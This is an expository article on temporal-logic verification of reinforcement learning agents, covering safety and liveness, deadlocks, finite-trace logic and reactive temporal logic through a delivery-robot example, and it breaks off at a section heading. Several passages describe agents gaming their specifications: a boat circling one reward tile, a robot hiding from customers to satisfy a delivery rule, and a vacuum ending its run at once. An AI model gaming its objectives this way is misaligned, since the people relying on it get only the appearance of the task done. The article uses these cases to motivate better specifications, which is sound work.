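# Liveness and halting in the temporal-logic verification of reinforcement learning agents

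## Agents, runs and the two kinds of temporal property

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how a system behaves over time, such as that a robot never enters a stairwell or eventually returns to its dock. In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL), a widely used variety, for reasoning about programs. Researchers now also apply it to reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Some use a formula as the training goal, and others check whether a trained agent satisfies one.

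Logical specifications are attractive partly because good rewards are hard to write. In their lecture slides *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, Alechina and Logan retell a case in which an agent steers a boat around a course and earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The agent learned to move back and forth over a single tile and made no progress around the course. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) argue that reward design is tedious and error-prone, and that a logical specification defines more precisely what the agent should do.

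A temporal formula can also describe a sequence of decisions, but the most mature verification tools examine one decision at a time, according to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026). Such a tool can show that a robot with an obstacle straight ahead never picks "forward", for any sensor noise within given bounds. This does not show whether the robot ever reaches its destination, which depends on a sequence of decisions.

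### Markov decision processes and policies

The usual model of an agent's environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability distribution over next states for each state and available action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Reinforcement learning adds a reward for each step, and temporal logic adds a labelling that lists the basic statements, or atomic propositions, true in each state.

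A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) uses a general definition, in which a policy assigns to every finite history a probability distribution over the actions available at its end. A robot that tries a door three times and then turns back follows a policy of this kind. Simpler policies depend only on the current state, and the simplest of these, which Kazemi and colleagues call positional, also involve no randomness. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a system that moves by chance alone.

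A path through an MDP is a sequence of alternating states and actions, starting with a state, in which every step has positive probability.

### The courier example

Many questions about time depend only on what can follow what, and a labelled transition system, a simpler model without probabilities, is enough for these. It consists of states and transitions between them, with each transition labelled by an action. *Reactive Temporal Logic* (van Glabbeek, 2020) defines a path in such a system as a finite or infinite alternating sequence of states and transitions that begins with a state.

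Take a small delivery robot, the courier. It has three states: Idle, in which no order is open; Pending, in which a customer waits for a delivery; and Off. The courier starts in Idle, and these are all its transitions:

| Action | Who takes it | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| request | customer | Idle | Pending |
| deliver | robot | Pending | Idle |
| wait | robot | Pending | Pending |
| stop | operator | Idle or Pending | Off |

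Off has no outgoing transition. One path of the courier is Idle –request→ Pending –wait→ Pending –deliver→ Idle.

The table's second column is a comment for the reader, since the transition system contains only states and named transitions. Anyone modelling the courier as an MDP has to decide how to represent the three parties. The robot's policy can choose between deliver and wait, while the customer and the operator might be represented as chance events. Off is also a problem, because the common definition of an MDP used in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) requires at least one action in every state, and Off has none.

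### Linear temporal logic

An LTL formula describes a single path. The smallest formulas are atomic propositions, and the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ⇒ (implies) combine them in the usual way. Four temporal operators describe when formulas hold along the path. In the table below, φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and "now" means the position on the path where one evaluates the formula.

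| Formula | Reading | Example for the courier |
|---|---|---|
| G φ (always) | φ holds now and at every later position | G ¬stop: the operator never stops the robot |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds now or at some later position | F deliver: a delivery happens sooner or later |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every position before that | (¬deliver) U request: a request happens, and no delivery comes before it |
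| X φ (next) | φ holds at the very next position | X request: the next event is a request |

The examples use the names of actions as propositions, although LTL propositions describe states. Van Glabbeek resolves this with a translation by De Nicola and Vaandrager. It inserts a state halfway along each transition with a visible action and makes the action's name true there and nowhere else. The path above then becomes Idle, request, Pending, wait, Pending, deliver, Idle, and the proposition deliver is true only at the sixth position.

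Extra positions of this sort change the meaning of formulas with X. Van Glabbeek therefore leaves X out, following the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who argued that it is incompatible with abstracting from irrelevant details of a system. X remains common where each step has a fixed meaning, as in grid-based games. For the boat race, Alechina and Logan write G(up ⇒ X((¬up) U right)), with similar clauses for the other tiles. Whenever the boat is on the tile "up", it must leave by the next step and stay off that tile until it reaches the tile "right". An agent that moves back and forth over one tile violates the formula.

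### Safety and liveness

Lamport introduced the terms safety and liveness in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). Earlier proofs about sequential programs had dealt with whether a program gives the right result if it ends, and whether it does end. Few concurrent programs end, so Lamport generalized the first claim to safety and the second to liveness. A safety property holds if a given event never happens, and a liveness property holds if a given event eventually happens.

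Alpern and Schneider defined the two terms exactly in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a property P as the set of infinite sequences of states on which it holds. P is a safety property if every infinite sequence σ outside P has a finite beginning α such that αβ lies outside P for every infinite continuation β. The "bad thing" has happened by the end of α and cannot be undone. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has at least one infinite continuation β such that αβ lies in P, which means that the "good thing" can still happen after any finite sequence of states.

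These definitions determine what can be proved from a log of a running system, which is always a finite sequence. Suppose a specification requires that no delivery follow a stop, G(stop ⇒ G ¬deliver), and a log of the real robot contains request, stop, deliver. The log refutes the formula, whatever happens later. Now suppose the specification is F deliver, and the log contains one request followed by a million waits. This log doesn't refute the formula, because appending a single deliver yields a path on which the formula holds, and the same is true for a log of any length. A log confirms F deliver as soon as it contains a delivery. No log can confirm or refute G F deliver, which requires infinitely many deliveries.

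Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, a violation of "deliver within ten steps of every request" can be detected at the tenth step after a request. But someone has to choose the number of steps, and a robot in heavy traffic may miss the deadline without any fault in its policy.

In the definition of liveness, the continuation β ranges over all sequences of states, including those that the system cannot produce. For example, the courier's transitions allow no delivery after the log "request, stop". F deliver is still a liveness property, because ruling out a later delivery requires knowing those transitions as well as the log.

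Safety and liveness properties also need different proofs. To prove safety, one looks for a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one typically looks for a quantity that falls as the system runs and cannot fall for ever, such as the distance to a destination. No such quantity exists for the courier while an order is open, because wait leads from Pending back to Pending.

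Many useful specifications mix the two kinds, and Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The formula (¬deliver) U request splits into "no delivery comes before the first request" and "a request eventually happens". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the larger example of an office robot that must visit two offices again and again, stay out of the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. Only the conference room clause is a safety property. A robot that never left the storeroom, where it starts, would satisfy that clause and fail all the others.

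According to an article in the software newsletter Computer Things, a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties. This is a sound rule of thumb, although deadlines such as the ten-step rule are exceptions. It explains why a specification for an agent usually needs liveness clauses as well.

### Halting, idling and refusing

An agent can "do nothing" in several ways, which need separate treatment. An agent halts when it takes no further step. The courier halts after a stop because no transition leads out of Off. A robot with a dead battery may also halt in Pending, even though deliver and wait are both still available in the model.

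An agent idles when it keeps taking steps that change nothing relevant. The courier idles if it receives a request and then keeps waiting forever. In the state named Idle, the courier merely has no open order; it can idle in the sense defined here only in Pending.

An agent refuses when it turns down a particular request at a definite moment, after which it can serve the next customer. The courier has no action for refusing, so a robot whose policy rules out certain orders can only wait once such an order is open, and its log would look exactly like that of a robot that idles. To tell the two apart, a modeller would have to add an action, say refuse, from Pending to Idle.

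Notation has helped to blur the difference between halting and idling. Alpern and Schneider's definitions require infinite sequences, so they extend a terminating run by repeating its last state for ever. Their follow-up report, *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986), explains that this treats the run as a non-terminating one. For a courier whose battery dies in Pending, the result is the sequence Idle, Pending, Pending, and so on. A courier that waits for ever produces the same sequence of states, but its path contains infinitely many actions, while the first courier's contains only one. An engineer would want to know which has occurred, since the first courier needs a new battery and the second a new policy.

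### Three requirements for the courier

Three formulas can now serve as requirements on the courier:

- R1 = G(request ⇒ F deliver)
- R2 = G(request ⇒ F(deliver ∨ stop))
- R3 = G(deliver ⇒ F(request ∨ stop))

R1 requires that every request is eventually followed by a delivery. A run in which the robot waits forever violates R1, and so does a run in which the operator presses stop while an order is open. R2 requires that every request is eventually followed by a delivery or a stop, so the run with the operator's stop satisfies it, but the endless wait still violates it.

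All three formulas have the form that Alpern and Schneider call "leads-to", in which one kind of event is always eventually followed by another. They count such properties as liveness properties, provided the second event is possible. A known weakness of this form, which Bacchiani (2026) notes in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, is that a formula like R1 holds trivially on any path without a request. Bacchiani's example is an agent that crosses a frozen lake to a goal under the rule that a visit to a square marked "act" must eventually lead to one marked "reset". Two paths reach the goal in eight moves and satisfy the specification. One visits "act" and then "reset", while the other never visits "act", so the rule plays no part in its success. The courier cannot directly prevent requests, because customers make them, but a robot that could drive out of the customers' sight might avoid requests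 and so satisfy R1 without delivering anything.

The same weakness limits how far one may relax R1. Kazemi and colleagues design a learning method for absolute liveness properties, a narrower class of properties that stay true when any finite sequence of events is added to the start of a path. R1 is outside this class, since adding a single unanswered request to the start of a request-free path makes it false. For a formula φ outside the class, they use F φ instead. For the courier, F R1 is a much weaker requirement than R1. If the robot receives one request and then waits forever, the rest of the path contains no requests, so R1 holds there and F R1 holds on the whole path.

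Under R3, somebody eventually places a new order or switches the robot off after every delivery. This seems wrong, because customers may need nothing more and the operator may leave the robot on. The robot may then stay in Idle forever without anyone being at fault. In defining a fair scheduler, a system that grants requests from several clients, van Glabbeek quotes the relevant principle, that the environment is "under no obligation to issue requests".

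Whether the courier satisfies these formulas depends on its transitions and on which paths count as runs, because a system satisfies a formula if the formula holds on all of its runs. For example, a path that consists of one request and ends in Pending violates both R1 and R2 if it is a complete run, but if the run continues, the path does not determine whether either formula holds. The same problem arises for R3 when a path ends in Idle just after a delivery.

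Van Glabbeek calls the paths that count as whole runs complete. If every finite path is complete, the courier may stop at any moment for no reason, and *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) observes that no interesting liveness property then holds. If only infinite paths are complete, as Alechina and Logan say LTL assumes, every run in which the operator presses stop is excluded. Neither definition works, so testing R1, R2 and R3 requires another way to decide which of the courier's paths are complete.

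## Runs that end, and how standard temporal logic treats them

Most work on temporal logic assumes that runs never end. It requires every state of a model to have at least one outgoing transition, a condition called totality. Every finite path can then be extended, so a path is complete exactly when it is infinite. Van Glabbeek calls this rule the default completeness criterion and notes that almost all work on temporal logic uses it implicitly.

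The courier is not total, because no transition leads out of Off. For such models, researchers extend the rule and count a path as complete if it is infinite or ends in a deadlock, which is any state without outgoing transitions. A robot that its operator has switched off on purpose is therefore in a deadlock, although in everyday computing the word suggests programs stuck waiting for one another.

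### The courier under the default criterion

Under the extended rule, the courier's complete paths are its infinite paths and the finite paths that end in Off. A path that ends in Idle or Pending is incomplete, because transitions lead out of both states.

R1, which requires a delivery after every request, fails in two ways. The operator may press stop while an order is open, which gives the complete path Idle –request→ Pending –stop→ Off. The robot may also wait forever.

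R2 allows a stop in place of a delivery, so only waiting forever violates it. Once a customer has placed an order, the courier stays in Pending until deliver or stop occurs. No complete path ends in Pending, so a run can avoid both actions only by repeating wait forever.

R3, which requires a new request or a stop after every delivery, is true. A delivery takes the courier to Idle, and only a request or a stop leads out of Idle. Since no complete path ends there, one of them must come next. But R3 holds only because the criterion excludes the run in which the courier makes its last delivery and then receives neither a request nor a stop.

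| Paths that count as complete | R1 | R2 | R3 | G ¬stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite paths only | fails | fails | holds | holds |
| Infinite paths and paths that end in a deadlock | fails | fails | holds | fails |
| All paths | fails | fails | fails | fails |

The last column shows why the extension matters. Under the infinite-paths rule, which excludes every path with a stop, the model satisfies "the operator never stops the robot", although the operator can press stop in two of the model's three states.

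The extended rule still excludes runs in which the robot's battery dies in Pending, since Pending is not a deadlock. To include them, a modeller has to add a transition, say "fail", from Pending to a new state with no outgoing transitions. R2 would then also fail on the path "request, fail".

### Self-loops and absorbing states

Many tools and definitions accept only total models. The usual remedy is to add a self-loop, a transition from a state to itself, to every deadlock. *Computation Tree Logic with Deadlock Detection* (van Glabbeek, Luttik and Trčka, 2009) points out that this gives the same results as the extended criterion for formulas without X, because the loop only repeats the final state and repetition doesn't affect the operators F, G and U. With a loop on Off, the courier still violates R1 and R2 and satisfies R3.

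PRISM makes this change automatically. It is a model checker, a program that tests a formula against all the runs of a model, and it handles probabilistic systems such as MDPs. According to the PRISM manual page *Loading And Building A Model*, it searches each model for reachable deadlocks and by default "fixes" them with self-loops. It also logs a warning, because deadlocks sometimes result from modelling errors. With the switch -nofixdl, PRISM instead reports an error and lists the deadlocks, as older versions did by default. Users can also check the property E[F "deadlock"], which holds if some path leads to a deadlock, and have PRISM display such a path. For the courier, PRISM would warn about Off, even though that deadlock is intended. The warning doesn't distinguish intended deadlocks from mistakes, so the user has to decide which each one is.

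Deadlocks are also a problem in reinforcement learning, because a policy must pick an action at the end of every finite path and a deadlocked state has no actions. The standard solution is to represent the end of an episode (a single attempt at a task) by an absorbing state, where every action leads back to the same state and earns a reward of 0.

Because an absorbing state gives zero reward, it doesn't change the total reward that an agent maximizes. Temporal formulas, however, depend on labels, and an absorbing state's labels repeat forever. Suppose a simulation ends each episode at the first delivery, in an absorbing state labelled "delivered". The formula G F delivered, which is meant to require endless deliveries, then holds after just one. Removing all labels from the absorbing state can instead make a formula fail when it should hold. A robot that kept its battery charged throughout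 the episode would violate G charged as soon as the episode ended. Modellers therefore have to choose these labels with the specification in mind.

### What the added loops hide

Once loops are added, a crash, a finished task and a deliberate halt all become the endless repetition of one state. Suppose the courier enters Off when its motor fails, when its shift ends and when the operator presses stop. A formula about states alone cannot distinguish these cases, but one that names actions, as R2 does with stop, can do so if the model gives the three events different names. Alternatively, the model can have three final states with different labels, such as "broken", "done" and "off".

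Under the extended criterion, X-free formulas also cannot distinguish halting from idling. Van Glabbeek and colleagues use the term livelock for a state whose only transition is a self-loop. A deadlock satisfies the same X-free formulas as a livelock with the same labels.

This causes trouble when a modeller builds a system from parts that run side by side. Suppose the courier has just entered Off and a lift door is about to close. If Off is a deadlock, the combined system's only remaining step is the closing of the door, so F close holds. If Off already has a self-loop, the combined system has an infinite path on which the courier loops forever and the door never closes, so F close fails. The two versions of Off satisfy the same formulas in isolation but give different results in the combined system. The modeller can avoid this error by combining the parts before adding loops.

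Van Glabbeek and colleagues propose a more general repair. They add one new state with a new label meaning "deadlocked", give it a self-loop, and draw a transition to it from every deadlock. Formulas can then distinguish a system that has halted from one that idles. Putting the new label directly on the deadlocks would be simpler, but they reject this because the resulting logic is too expressive. It would distinguish a robot that has halted from one that must still take one unobservable internal step before halting.

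### The next step at the end of a run

F, G and U need no change on a finite path, because their definitions refer only to positions that the path contains. X refers to the next position, which may not exist. Van Glabbeek considers declaring X φ false at the last state, whatever φ is, but notes that ¬X φ and X ¬φ would then no longer be equivalent, as they are on infinite paths, because X φ and X ¬φ would both be false at the last state. This is his second reason for leaving X out, besides Lamport's argument about irrelevant details.

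Specifications for learning agents often contain X. The rule for the boat race, for example, requires a boat on the tile "up" to leave at the next step. If the race ends while the boat is on "up", one could argue either that the boat broke the rule or that it had no chance to comply. Deadlines raise the same question, because "within ten steps" is shorthand for a disjunction of formulas with up to ten X's, and an order with that deadline may arrive three steps before the run ends.

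### Linear temporal logic on finite traces

Instead of making every run infinite, one can use a logic for finite runs. *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (Campbell and Greenberg, 2021) reports that for nearly thirty years after Pnueli's 1977 paper, researchers generally believed that proofs about infinite runs carried over to finite ones. It credits Baier and McIlraith with first observing, in 2006, that some formulas are valid only on infinite runs. De Giacomo and Vardi studied the finite version of linear temporal logic systematically in 2013, under the name LTLf.

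LTLf has the same syntax as LTL, but its formulas describe finite traces. A finite trace is a non-empty, finite sequence that lists the propositions true at each position of a run. The clauses below are for a trace with positions 0 to n and follow *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026).

| Formula | Condition for it to hold at position k |
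|---|---|
| p | p is true at k |
| X φ (strong next) | k < n, and φ holds at k + 1 |
| N φ (weak next) | k = n, or φ holds at k + 1 |
| F φ | φ holds at some position from k to n |
| G φ | φ holds at every position from k to n |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds at some position m from k to n, and φ holds at every position from k to m − 1 |

The two versions of "next" differ only at the last position, where X φ is always false and N φ is always true. With both operators, the lost equivalence holds in a new form, since ¬X φ means the same as N ¬φ. The formula N false, usually abbreviated "last", is true only at the last position, because at any earlier position it would require false to hold at the next one.

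Whoever writes the specification for the boat race must choose between X and N, because a race that ends on the tile "up" violates the rule written with X but satisfies the rule written with N.

Every LTLf trace ends, and Campbell and Greenberg include this as an axiom, F last, which is false on every infinite trace. The formula G X true, which means that every position has a successor, holds on every infinite trace and on no finite one. LTLf therefore applies only to runs that are certain to end, and runs that may or may not end require a different logic.

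LTLf treats a log as the whole run, so F deliver is false on a log with a request and a million waits. In the previous section, the same log neither confirmed nor refuted F deliver, because the run might continue.

### Why recurrence disappears

On infinite traces, G F p requires p to be true infinitely often, and F G p requires p to be true at every position from some point on. If p means "the light is on", a light that blinks forever satisfies G F p but violates F G p.

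On a finite trace, G F p and F G p both mean that p is true at the last position, n. If G F p holds, then F p holds at n, and since no positions follow n, p is true there. Conversely, if p is true at n, then F p holds at every position, so G F p holds. If F G p holds, then p is true from some position through to the end of the trace, which includes n. Conversely, if p is true at n, then G p holds at n, so F G p holds. Both formulas are therefore equivalent to F(last ∧ p), where last is true only at n.

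The collapse can turn a sensible specification into an impossible one. The office robot of the previous section had to visit two offices again and again, written as G F office1 ∧ G F office2. On a finite trace, this formula requires the robot to be in both offices at the last step. For the courier, G F deliver is false on every finite path under the translation that places each action halfway between two states, because the path ends in a state, where no action is true.

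LTLf loses other distinctions in the same way. Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2022), in *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*, note that F G(p ∨ q) and F G p ∨ F G q are equivalent only on finite traces. An agent that moves back and forth between two rooms forever eventually stays within the pair but never settles in either room. When a finite trace stops, the agent is in one of the rooms, and under LTLf this counts as having settled there.

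Added self-loops have the same effect on a run that ends. Van Glabbeek and colleagues showed that an X-free formula holds on a finite path exactly when it holds on the infinite path that repeats the last state forever. For such formulas, LTLf and the default criterion therefore give the same result on each run that ends in a deadlock, although they differ in which paths count as runs.

### Formulas that mean the same on both kinds of trace

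Artale and colleagues identify formulas for which it does not matter whether traces are finite or infinite. They work in a richer logic with objects and quantifiers, and their results for plain LTL are a special case.

One family consists of the formulas built from propositions and negated propositions using only ∧, ∨, F and U, such as F deliver and (¬deliver) U request. A finite trace satisfies such a formula exactly if all its infinite continuations do, and an infinite trace satisfies it exactly if some finite prefix does. If the log contains a delivery, for example, F deliver is true in both logics.

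The mirror-image family uses G in place of F and "release" in place of U. Release requires one formula to hold up to and including the moment when another becomes true, or for ever if that moment never comes. G ¬stop belongs to this family. A finite trace satisfies a formula in the family if and only if at least one of its infinite continuations does, and an infinite trace satisfies it if and only if every one of its finite prefixes does.

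Artale and colleagues prove that two formulas from the same family are equivalent on finite traces if and only if they are equivalent on infinite ones. This helps tool builders, because tools routinely replace a formula with a simpler equivalent, and within either family a replacement that is correct for one kind of trace is also correct for the other. G F p and F G p belong to neither family because they combine F with G. R1 is also excluded, because it has F deliver inside a G.

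A second test, called insensitivity to infiniteness, is useful for R1. Planning researchers sometimes run an LTLf specification through a tool for infinite traces by adding an endless tail to each finite trace. In the tail, a proposition "end" is true and all others are false. A formula passes the test if every finite trace that satisfies it still satisfies it with the tail added. R1 passes because the tail contains no requests, but G charged fails because "charged" is false in the tail.

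For formulas that fail the test, Artale and colleagues give a translation that restricts each temporal operator to the time before the end. It turns F φ into F(φ ∧ ¬end) and G charged into G(charged ∨ end). Like the "deadlocked" label of van Glabbeek and colleagues, the proposition "end" marks where the run stopped, which lets an infinite trace represent a finite run faithfully.

### Agents that choose when the trace ends

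So far we have taken the end of a trace as given. LTLf synthesis automatically constructs a strategy that satisfies a formula whatever the environment does, and it lets the agent decide when to end the trace. In *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures*, Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith (2018) recommend this approach for programs that should terminate, such as business processes and some robot controllers. They also show how an agent's choice of when to end the trace can defeat a specification.

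Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean a living room and a bedroom but must not vacuum a room while the cat is in it. The task would be impossible if the cat never moved, so the specification has the form "assumption ⇒ duties", where the assumption includes that the cat eventually leaves each room. A robot can satisfy this formula without cleaning anything by ending the trace at its first move. On a trace with one position, the cat is in some room and does not leave it, so the assumption is false and the implication is true.

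The paper fixes this by evaluating the assumption and the objective on different traces. The assumption about the environment has its ordinary LTL meaning over the whole infinite trace, while the agent's objective remains an LTLf formula about the finite part before the agent stops. Whenever the assumption holds, a winning strategy must stop, and the finite part must satisfy the objective. Stopping at the first move no longer helps, because the cat may still leave later.

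If some strategy guarantees a plain LTLf specification, then some strategy guarantees it within a fixed number of steps. Camacho and colleagues prove that this is no longer true once the specification depends on an assumption about the infinite trace. For example, suppose a robot has to wait for a customer and then hand over a parcel, and the customer is assumed to come eventually. The robot can always succeed, but there is no upper limit on the number of steps it may need.

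There is no need to separate the assumption from the duties when the assumption is in the safe fragment of LTL, which consists of formulas built from propositions, their negations, ∧, ∨, X and release. The paper proves that "assumption ⇒ duties" then works on finite traces, provided that weak next replaces X in the assumption. The danger is in assumptions that something will eventually happen, because they are false if the run ends first.

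### Systems in which only some parts stop

A system can also keep running after one of its parts has halted. *Asynchronous Composition of LTL Properties over Infinite and Finite Traces* (Bombardelli and Tonetta, 2023) studies software components that take turns under a scheduler. A component's trace is finite if the component crashes or the scheduler stops selecting it, even when the trace of the whole system is infinite.

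One of their examples has three components. The sender receives a message and tries to pass it on, the forwarder outputs the messages it gets from the sender, and the logger records a failure if the sender has been trying for a certain number of steps. The specification for the whole system is that every message leads to an output or a recorded failure. The sender's own specification is that, after receiving a message, it keeps trying to pass it on until it succeeds.

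Now suppose the sender crashes while trying. Under LTLf its trace violates its specification, because the success never comes. An analysis that assumes all components meet their specifications would then exclude the crash, which is the case the logger exists to handle. Bombardelli and Tonetta therefore use a weak semantics for truncated traces, adapted from work by Eisner, Fisman and colleagues. It agrees with ordinary LTL on infinite traces. At the end of a finite trace, it treats every basic statement as true, so an obligation that is still open does not count as a violation. The crashed sender then meets its specification, the analysis includes the crash, and the requirement holds because of the logger. Bombardelli and Tonetta apply the same idea to a car's emergency brake, where a watchdog component backs up the actuator. Their method can verify whether the car still brakes in time if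 the actuator stops working.

The weak reading suits assumptions about parts that may fail, but it would be a poor standard for judging an agent's work. Under it, a courier whose trace ends right after a request satisfies F deliver, and so does one that never moves.

| Trace that ends right after a request | F deliver | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Last state repeated for ever | false | false |
| LTLf | false | false |
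| Weak truncated semantics | true | true |

### Describing infinite runs by their prefixes

LTLf has a large practical advantage over LTL because a program can translate any LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a trace step by step and accepts or rejects it at the end. Synthesis from LTL needs deterministic automata that read infinite traces, and these automata are notoriously hard to construct. But LTLf cannot express recurrence. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) combines the strengths of both logics by using LTLf formulas to describe the finite prefixes of an infinite trace.

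The logic LTLf+ puts one of four quantifiers in front of an LTLf formula φ and allows the results to be combined with ¬, ∧ and ∨. Each quantifier corresponds to a class in the hierarchy of temporal properties that Manna and Pnueli described in 1990.

| Formula | Number of prefixes on which φ must hold | Class | Courier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∀φ | all | safety | No delivery ever follows a stop |
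| ∃φ | at least one | guarantee | A delivery happens |
| ∀∃φ | infinitely many | recurrence | Deliveries never cease |
| ∃∀φ | all but finitely many | persistence | From some point on, no order is open |

The property "deliveries never cease" is written G F deliver in LTL. In LTLf+ it is written ∀∃ F(last ∧ deliver), which means that infinitely many prefixes of the trace end with a delivery. On a single finite trace, G F deliver is equivalent to F(last ∧ deliver), which only requires the trace to end with a delivery. Applying the ∀∃ quantifier over prefixes makes this formula express recurrence again.

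R1 can also be read as an LTLf formula, which holds on a prefix if every request so far has had a later delivery. On an infinite trace, R1 is equivalent to ∀∃ R1, which holds if infinitely many prefixes satisfy the LTLf formula. To see this, suppose every request is eventually followed by a delivery. If there are infinitely many requests, there are also infinitely many deliveries, and no older request is open at any of them. If there are only finitely many requests, none is open after the last delivery needed. Conversely, if infinitely many prefixes have no open request, no request can remain open forever.

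LTLf+ can express exactly the same properties as LTL, but it applies only to infinite traces, so a modeller who uses it for the courier still has to put a loop on Off. Synthesis for LTLf+ has the same worst-case complexity as for LTLf. However, model checking, which decides whether a given model satisfies a formula, can require exponential memory for LTLf+, whereas polynomial memory is enough for LTL. Aminof and colleagues avoid this increase with a related logic, PPLTL+, whose finite-trace formulas describe each prefix backwards from its end.

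De Giacomo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*, adapt the method to MDPs. They translate each finite-trace formula into a finite automaton, convert these automata into a single automaton for infinite traces, and combine it with the MDP. They then find the policy with the highest probability of reaching a suitable end component, a set of states and actions within which the agent can remain forever with probability 1. The infinite-trace automaton may leave some moves open, which the policy chooses along with the agent's actions. They prove that this freedom doesn't change the highest achievable probability, which makes the construction simpler than its counterpart for synthesis without probabilities.

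Until 2026 these techniques were available only to people who wrote their specifications in LTLf+. Researchers knew that every LTL formula had an LTLf+ equivalent but had no direct procedure for finding it. Weinhuber and colleagues supply the first translation. It begins by rewriting the formula into a normal form, using every combination of subformulas that might hold infinitely often or hold forever from some point on. Each combination yields a simpler formula, plus checks that the combination occurs. These formulas and checks can then be translated into LTLf+ in linear time.

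The normal form can be exponentially longer than the original formula. The paper shows that the whole route from LTL to an automaton is nevertheless doubly exponential in the worst case, like the established routes. This bound doesn't determine which route is faster on typical specifications. The translation does make it possible to use finite-automaton minimization, a standard and efficient procedure, to help with problems stated in LTL.

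### Choosing the kind of trace

Finite traces suit tasks with a natural end, such as a business process that finishes, a plan that reaches its goal, or an episodic game that ends with a result. These tasks have a last step, so a requirement such as "the robot is back at its dock at the end" is easy to state. Being able to use finite automata is also a considerable practical benefit. Weinhuber and colleagues report that LTLf synthesis is approaching the performance of model checking, which industry already uses.

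Infinite traces suit agents with no planned end, such as a patrol robot or a controller for a building's heating. The designers know that the hardware will eventually fail, but they don't know when, and they have no reason to single out any particular step as the last. An infinite trace therefore describes the run better than a finite trace of arbitrary length. Aminof and colleagues add that even a planning problem with a finite goal usually has an infinite part, since the environment continues to respond for as long as the agent acts. In the vacuum cleaner example, the cat belongs to this infinite part. Training complicates the choice between finite and infinite traces, because developers often impose time limits on episodes even when the task itself has none.

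The courier needs some finite runs and some infinite ones. If nobody orders anything after the last delivery, the run is a finite path that ends in Idle. The default criterion excludes this path and so makes R3 true. Applying LTLf to all the courier's finite paths would include it, but would also include the path on which the robot takes an order and then stops in Pending for no reason. The two paths look alike in the model because each ends in a state with outgoing transitions. However, only the customer and the operator can act in Idle, while the robot itself can deliver in Pending.

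## Actions that the environment can block

A rule for complete paths can treat Idle and Pending differently if the specification lists the actions that depend on somebody other than the robot. Van Glabbeek's reactive temporal logic adds such a list to LTL. It is named for reactive systems, which interact with their environment while they run. He considers standard temporal logic adequate only for closed systems, which have no such interaction.

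### The vending machine

Van Glabbeek's example is a vending machine that accepts a coin, produces a pretzel, and is then ready for the next coin. It has two states, here called Ready and Paid. The action coin leads from Ready to Paid, and the action pretzel leads back.

Both states have an outgoing transition, so under the default criterion the only complete path from Ready is the infinite one, on which coins and pretzels alternate for ever. Two formulas hold on this path:

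- G(coin ⇒ F pretzel), which requires a pretzel after every coin
- G(pretzel ⇒ F coin), which requires a new coin after every pretzel

The machine's owner would want the first formula proved. The second is wrong as a claim about customers, since there may never be another customer after a sale. Both formulas get the same result in standard LTL because the model does not record that inserting a coin requires a customer, while the machine can produce a pretzel by itself. R3, which requires a new request or a stop after every delivery, holds for the courier for the same bad reason.

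### Complete paths relative to a set B

An action is blocking if it needs the environment's cooperation, so that the environment can prevent it for ever. B is the set of blocking actions. For the courier, the environment consists of the customer and the operator. Van Glabbeek writes P ⊨_B φ for the judgement "P satisfies φ given B". Formulas keep their syntax and their meaning on a single path, and only the choice of complete paths changes:

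*A path is complete given B if it is infinite, or if it ends in a state whose outgoing transitions all carry actions in B.*

A system may stop only in a state where the environment can block every outgoing action. Van Glabbeek (2021), in *Modelling Mutual Exclusion in a Process Algebra with Time-outs*, calls this criterion B-progress, where B is the set of actions the environment can block. Spronck, Luttik and Willemse (2024), in *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal μ-Calculus Formulae*, use the same criterion with a different temporal logic and call a state B-locked if all its outgoing actions are in B. A deadlock is B-locked whatever B contains, because it has no outgoing actions. If B is empty, only deadlocks are B-locked, and the judgement is the same as in ordinary LTL.

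For the vending machine, let B = {coin}. Ready is now locked but Paid is not, so the complete paths are the infinite one and every finite path that ends in Ready. A pretzel follows every coin on all of these paths, so the first formula still holds. The second formula fails on the path Ready –coin→ Paid –pretzel→ Ready, where one customer buys a pretzel and no other customer comes.

For the courier, let B = {request, stop}. Only these two actions lead out of Idle, so Idle is locked, as is Off. Pending is not locked, because the robot can deliver or wait there. R1 and R2 still fail for the reasons given in the previous section, and R3 now fails too, on the path Idle –request→ Pending –deliver→ Idle.

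The path on which the robot takes an order and then halts in Pending for no reason is still incomplete. The set B thus separates two paths that the default criterion and LTLf must each treat the same way.

R3 fails only if B contains both request and stop. With B = {request}, no run can end in Idle, because stop leads out of Idle and is not in B. If no customer comes, the operator must eventually switch the robot off, so R3 holds again. Leaving an action out of B therefore assumes that the environment never blocks it. Van Glabbeek compares B to a "disclaimer on the wrapping", because the result is valid only in an environment that blocks nothing outside B.

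### The effect of a larger B

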